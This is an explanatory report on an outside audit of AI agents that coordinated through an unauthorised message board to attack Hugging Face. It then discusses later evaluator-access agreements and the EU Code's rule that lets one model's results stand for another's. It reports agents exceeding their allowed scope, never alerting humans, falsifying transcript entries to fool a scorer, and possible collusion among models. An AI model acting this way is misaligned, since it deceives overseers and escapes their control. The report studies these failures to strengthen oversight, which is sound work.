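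Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms and limitations at length, so readers can judge how much their audit established from records.

### The terms of the investigation

The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days but invited them back when they raised questions about the data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

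1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out three topics from a list METR had earlier published for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that. On the wider pattern, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the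 incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They felt this pressure even though they had refused payment, but they stand by their conclusions.

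### Checking that the records were complete

The investigators could not query the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

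The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could study only the data OpenAI gave them. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found authors for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

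For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They found exactly where in the transcripts 93 of them were written and identified the probable author of six more, but could not find an author for the last one. One miss in 100 puts the missing share below about 4.7% with 95% confidence, which supports their estimate that the transcripts included the agents that wrote over 95% of the messages.

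This check can find a gap only if one set of records contains something the other lacks. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board would be missing from both. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

Still, the repeated visits greatly improved the audit. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have based their account on less than a third of the activity. They learned only on the third visit that some transcripts contained false entries.

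### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI switched off the cybersecurity filters that had got in the way and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold.

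This weakens the evidence because the agents made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and because they tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, Sol described a deceptive act against Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. A second copy of the same model is likely to share the first one's bias, so its agreement adds little evidence.

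Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it lied in its analysis, particularly since reading about agents that had worked together might encourage it to protect them. They noticed no lies but doubted they would have caught one.

They checked what they could by hand, reading many of the messages, the passages Sol had picked out and some random parts of transcripts. Checking the passages Sol picked can expose false claims about them, but it doesn't show what Sol left out. Reading random parts can reveal omissions, but only if a person reads enough of them. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, but using one would have required OpenAI to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

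The timing of the agents' actions was easier to verify. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes.

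### What the records established

The records are strong evidence that the agents attacked Hugging Face and worked together to do it, but less reliable evidence of the agents' motives.

| Subject | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Sol decided which transcripts showed an agent taking part |
| Sequence | An agent set up the main board on July 8. Most agents on it had joined the attack by the afternoon of July 11. Many stopped running early on July 12, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 | The investigators had to reconstruct the times |
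| Stated reasons | Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 hoped to learn about the program that scored their test, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents | The investigators had no time to check Sol's classifications carefully |
| Awareness | Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none tried to alert a person | Sol may have missed exceptions |

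A real break-in is better evidence of what these agents can do than any practice target. The finding that no agent tried to alert a person is weaker, because it depends on Sol's search having found every attempt. The search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person.

### Why causal questions need experiments

One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave two reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". To find out whether the other agents' example made a difference, one would have to know what the same agent would have done without it. The effect of that example is

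P(joins the attack | sees the others' messages) − P(joins the attack | does not see them).

The records give a good estimate of the first probability. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The records can't be used to estimate the second probability, because all these agents had seen the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, but they are a poor comparison because they may have had easier tasks or less time.

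With access to the model, an auditor could recreate the situation and run it many times with and without the messages. If 90 of 100 agents joined when they saw the messages and 60 of 100 joined when they didn't, the messages would have raised the rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 41. The auditor could use the same method to test the effect of making the task solvable or giving the agents an easy way to alert a person. An experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been possible in principle, but Sol would have been only a proxy for the internal model that most of the agents used.

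The seventh question, whether the test contributed to the behaviour, is also causal. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route. Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents' reasoning makes this plausible, but the transcripts included only agents that had used the board. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often agents cheated on possible and impossible tasks across all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

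Records of the attack also can't show which part of training caused the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. An auditor could test this by putting checkpoints from before and after that training in the same situation. Any other training between those checkpoints could also affect the result, so the best test would be to repeat the training run without the collaboration training. Training code could show what the developer rewarded, but not how much the reward contributed to the attack.

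### When the records contain false entries

The investigators found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they examined. The 7% is a share of transcripts, not of entries. The false entries they found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign that an agent had falsified its record on a large scale. According to their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators.

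The 7% is a minimum, because Sol also did this search and missed several cases the investigators knew about. If it detected half of the affected transcripts, the true share was about 15%. Nobody knows how well it would detect subtle falsification, so the small number of obvious cases is weak evidence that subtle ones were rare.

The main findings on scale and sequence are fairly reliable because they rest on thousands of messages and hundreds of transcripts. Hugging Face also reported shutting the agents out on July 13, which matches the transcripts. Claims that something did not happen are less reliable. For example, the investigators found no agent that had succeeded in erasing part of its transcript, but a successful erasure would be hard to detect from the transcript itself.

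Auditors working from records should therefore compare them with logs that the audited system could not alter, such as those of the company it attacked. The tamper-proof storage that OpenAI proposed in September would not solve this problem, because it would preserve false entries along with true ones. The agents' written reasoning seems to have been more reliable than the record of their actions. A search for agents that planned to falsify their reasoning found none, though Sol did that search too.

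### Testing the internal models directly

METR had much better access to internal models in an audit it published in May, two months before the attack. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge.

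In such an audit, METR can choose the conditions and change them to test an explanation. But a model may behave better or worse in a test than in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Auditors can use records of real work to check whether test results carry over, then run experiments to test explanations drawn from those records.

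Access to a model also helps only if the test covers the situation in question. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version with fewer safeguards, on software tasks. Less than two weeks later, Sol agents were using the message board. A test of how well a model completes software tasks can't be expected to show what hundreds of agents will do when they find one another.

Two other METR projects from 2026 show how much the terms of access can vary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial in July and August in which METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers worked under escort on devices supplied by OpenAI. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from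 Anthropic's internal report.

| Audit | What the outsiders had | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models with their reasoning, non-public information | Could decide which non-public information to release |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a version with fewer safeguards, its reasoning | Had to approve the published text |
| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts, messages, interviews; no access to the internal model | Could redact non-public information |
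| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal report | Could redact any part or veto publication |

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its review. But a veto can still mislead readers about audits in general, because they never see the reports that a company blocks.

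### The agreements of November 16

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". In October, METR proposed a way to assess how badly a developer's agents might plausibly behave. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that independent researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, which auditors need to run the experiments that the Hugging Face investigators could not.

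On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Checkpoints, the model's attempts in training and testing, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
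| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff; six weeks | Nothing about models used only internally |
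| Goodfire | Examine models' internals during training and help to correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

METR's assessment comes closest to supplying what the Hugging Face investigation lacked, because METR can query checkpoints, set its own priorities and run experiments to draw out bad behaviour. But the assessment covers only one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

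Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer's monitoring trial. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow tasks and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of the four can talk to employees. Thezvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, says OpenAI can in many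 cases approve the members of the assessors' teams.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Thezvi says the ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. The three may resent OpenAI, but they also know how it dealt with outside evaluators.

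OpenAI answers that assessments of this kind have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. According to Boise State Public Radio, the company says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge AI companies signed in September.

The Hugging Face investigation supports the critics on one important point, because the investigators depended on OpenAI to collect their records. On August 3, after the first visit, they proposed a broader set but offered to continue without it. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records, saying the full set would take substantial extra time. It supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit, but by then the investigators had reported that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. Employee-like access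 would let assessors look for such gaps themselves, and internal discussions and unplanned conversations with staff would help them learn which records exist.

Anthropic has promised broader access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports on an arrangement with six METR researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes it but argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators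 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

If the OpenAI assessments began when the company signed the agreements, Transluce's first one would end in late December 2026 and Apollo's in March 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

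## When European rules let one model's results stand for another's

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to these assessments voluntarily and negotiated the terms. In the European Union, the law requires the developer of a very capable model to assess its risks, and the standard way to comply includes evaluation by outsiders. But the developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is close enough to an older one. The developer then draws conclusions about the new model from the older one, much as outsiders do when they study a proxy, but with far better access to both.

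### The Code and the law behind it

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed safety rules expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

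Those rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, and other companies must show it another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The chapter's opening objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

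Under Measure 1.2, a developer has to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every developer has to consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

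### Similarly safe or safer

Appendix 2 lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the reference model:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out on July 10, 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable results, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
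2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

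1. After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

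The safeguards don't have to be identical. A developer could replace one filter with another, as long as it has no reason to expect that the change would make the model materially more dangerous. The developer also has to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

Under the first condition for reference models, a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. A new model may therefore avoid outside evaluation by comparison with one that no outsider evaluated either. This will matter less as newer models outperform those of 2025 and so fail the benchmark condition.

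### Which duties fall away

| Duty | Clause | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Appendix 3.5 | Falls away for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Measure 3.5 | Falls away for that risk |
| An updated report on the company's most capable models at least every six months | Measure 7.6 | Falls away if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
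| A public summary of the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Measure 10.2 | Falls away |
| A public summary of the company's safety framework, where needed | Measure 10.2 | Falls away if all the company's models qualify |

The developer still has to test the model itself, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. Under Measure 7.3, the developer has to justify its use of the rule in its Model Report, condition by condition. Measure 7.6 also requires a new report when something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, which can include an incident involving the reference model.

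The AI Office can therefore check the comparison, but hardly anyone else can. Outside evaluators lose their guaranteed access before and after release, and the public may never learn that the developer relied on the rule or which reference model it chose.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped. That is a long time if the reference model turned out to be dangerous, but the delay applies only to those duties. Measure 4.2 still requires the developer to act if it concludes that the new model's risks are unacceptable.

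There is a good case for some such rule, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a developer may release several closely related models in a year. A talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. The company would demonstrate the safety of Opus and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. Evaluators could then spend their time on Opus, where dangerous abilities would probably appear first.

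### An invented example: a smaller model distilled from an assessed one

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and distils it into one a tenth of the size. It offers both through the same interface and finds the following for cyberattacks:

| | Reference model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks completed when the model cooperates | 64% | 49% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 80% |

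The smaller model is clearly less capable, so it meets the benchmark condition if the developer uses only tests of ability. But it also refuses less often. If refusals don't depend on the difficulty of the task, the share of harmful requests that end in a completed attack is

reference: 0.05 × 0.64 = 3.2%

smaller model: 0.20 × 0.49 = 9.8%.

The less capable model helps attackers three times as often, so the condition on safeguards should disqualify it, provided the developer has measured the refusals. A developer that follows the rest of the chapter should discover the problem, because Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards more thoroughly the more their safety case depends on them.

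Suppose both models refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the developer publishes the smaller model's weights. Anyone could then run it without filters and train away its refusals. If the case for the reference model's safety depended on its safeguards, publishing the weights creates a materially different way to cause harm, and the smaller model doesn't qualify. It might still qualify if the developer had shown that the reference model would be acceptable without any safeguards.

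### An invented example: a larger successor with equal scores

Next, suppose the developer trains a larger successor to the assessed model, and each model answers 198 of 200 questions correctly on a test of single steps in a cyberattack. The true success rates are 98.5% per step for the old model and 99.5% for the new one, but the test is too short and too easy to show the difference. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins an attack, the chances of completing a 100-step attack are

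old model: 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

new model: 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

A developer that looked only at the scores would conclude that the models were equal. The safety margin ought to prevent this conclusion, because the true rates of two models that each score 198 out of 200 could still differ by about two percentage points in either direction. But the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin has to be, or require the comparison to include a test with long tasks.

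The remaining condition should also be hard for the larger successor to meet. Developers usually train a larger model because they expect it to be more capable, so a developer would struggle to argue that it foresaw no relevant difference. Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe how the model differs from its other models, and the AI Office could compare that description with the claim of equality. A strict reading of Appendix 2.2 would therefore exclude this model, although a developer could argue for a more generous reading.

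Small increases can also add up. If each of ten successors scores one point higher than the model before it, and the developer treats each gain as minor, the tenth scores ten points above the original. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become a reference. The AI Office could prevent this drift by requiring developers to compare each new model with one that outsiders evaluated.

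### How well the conditions work

The rule's main strength is that it applies results from a more capable model to an equally or less capable one. If a strong model can't carry out an attack despite great effort from its testers, a weaker relative probably can't either. Researchers who studied the small versions of GPT-2 had to reason from weaker models to a stronger one, as would anyone who used the proposed analog models to certify a frontier model. Under the rule, the developer also knows how it built both models.

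This reasoning works for abilities but much less well for behaviour. Sycophancy and unsafe answers have increased with size in some model families and not in others, so lower scores on ability tests don't show that a model behaves as well as the reference. The condition on tendencies and safeguards addresses this, but it covers only differences that the developer knows about, so a developer that looks less carefully will find it easier to meet. The duty to test the new model limits this problem, but removing the outside evaluators means losing the people most likely to notice what the developer missed.

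The condition on new ways to cause harm has the same weakness. Few people would have predicted before July 2026 that hundreds of agents would organise an attack through an unauthorised message board. If two models each behave well alone but only one cooperates readily with copies of itself, ordinary benchmarks won't show the difference, so a developer would have to think of the scenario before testing for it.

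Relying on one assessment also loses the benefit of repetition. Suppose five related models share a flaw, and an outside evaluation of any one of them has a 20% chance of missing it. Evaluating all five instead of only the reference model would reduce the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to about 0.03% (0.2⁵), if the chances were independent. Real evaluations would often miss the flaw for the same reasons, so the benefit would be smaller, but it would rarely be zero.

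### What outside evaluators should receive

Unless an exception applies, Appendix 3.5 entitles independent evaluators to the same kinds of resources that the developer's own teams get under Appendix 3.4. These include, where appropriate, the model's activations, gradients, raw scores and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering support. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

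The words "appropriate" and "adequate" leave much to the developer's judgment, and Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to give them a definite meaning. A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint any who are qualified. It must then account for the resulting uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

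After release, Measure 3.5 gives evaluators free use of the most capable version of the model on the market, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The measure doesn't mention activations or gradients, but it gives evaluators stronger rights to publish. As long as they follow the rules on security and disclosure, the developer can't retaliate against them or normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days. This is a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic held over METR's review of its risk report.

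The Code's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially or operationally. If Accenture and Anthropic wanted to count Accenture's work as an evaluation under the Code, their joint business group would seem hard to reconcile with that definition.

Developers have reasons to limit access, and the Code recognizes several of them. Someone who can read a model's activations and gradients may find it easier to steal the model, so Appendix 3.4 allows for extra security. Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights, and evaluators must protect trade secrets. Cost is another reason, especially for small companies, which can ask the AI Office for help. But some protections conflict with good testing. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting a model's output to make its weights harder to steal, but this could leave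 an evaluator with too few answers to detect a rare failure. A secure facility protects the weights better than restricting the test does, and a developer can relax the limit for an evaluator who works in one.

### The Commission's power to examine a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, so the office doesn't have to depend on evaluators chosen by the developer. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has requested under Article 91 isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

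Article 92 gives the Commission access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Those words left open how far the access went. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, settles much of this. Under its Article 2, the Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
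- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction
- any level of access that the developer's employees have

The Commission's request has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer can't impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also have the developer turn off logging during the tests, which would keep the questions secret from the developer.

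This is the kind of access that OpenAI's chief executive promised to outside evaluators, and it is legally enforceable. The Commission could also determine whether customers get the model that the developer assessed by examining the weights and the machines that run them. The regulation doesn't specifically list training data or the right to repeat part of a training run, though its broad wording on employee access might cover them. An investigator would need both to test what caused a behaviour.

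The choice of access determines how much confidence an evaluation deserves. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, from time-limited audits of a system at the first level to continuous checks at the fourth that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The Commission's powers could support work at quite different points on such a scale:

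| What the Commission uses | What it could conclude | What would still need more |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and written answers | Whether the developer's account is complete and consistent | Whether the account is true |
| An interface | That the model can do something dangerous, or that a reported score is plausible | Which weights are behind the interface, and whether rare failures exist |
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Which model customers use, and how it behaves without its safeguards | What happened during training |
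| Training records and repeated access over time as well | Whether the developer's account of training matches the evidence | Whether any record is missing or false |

A brief test through an interface can refute a developer's claim that a model is "similarly safe". Confirming it takes much more work, because the Commission would have to compare the two models' safeguards and tendencies as well as their scores.

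### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of questions covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluation. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

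The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On September 11, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support such testing.

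On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. It asked how many had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

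These were still requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Commission's earlier step as an investigation, citing Euronews, but Virkkunen said in November that investigations could follow. Public reports up to early December mention no evaluation under Article 92, though one could have taken place without an announcement.

Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters for outside evaluation. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, but the Code requires the full assessment, including outside evaluation, mainly when a developer puts a model on the market. Measure 1.2 requires developers to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, but those lighter checks don't have to meet Appendix 3's standards or involve outsiders.

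Some critics want the Commission to make more use of its existing powers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations and to move on from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

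*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes the related criticism that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would be particularly useful for the "similarly safe or safer" rule, which depends heavily on which benchmarks a developer considers relevant and how large an increase it considers minor.
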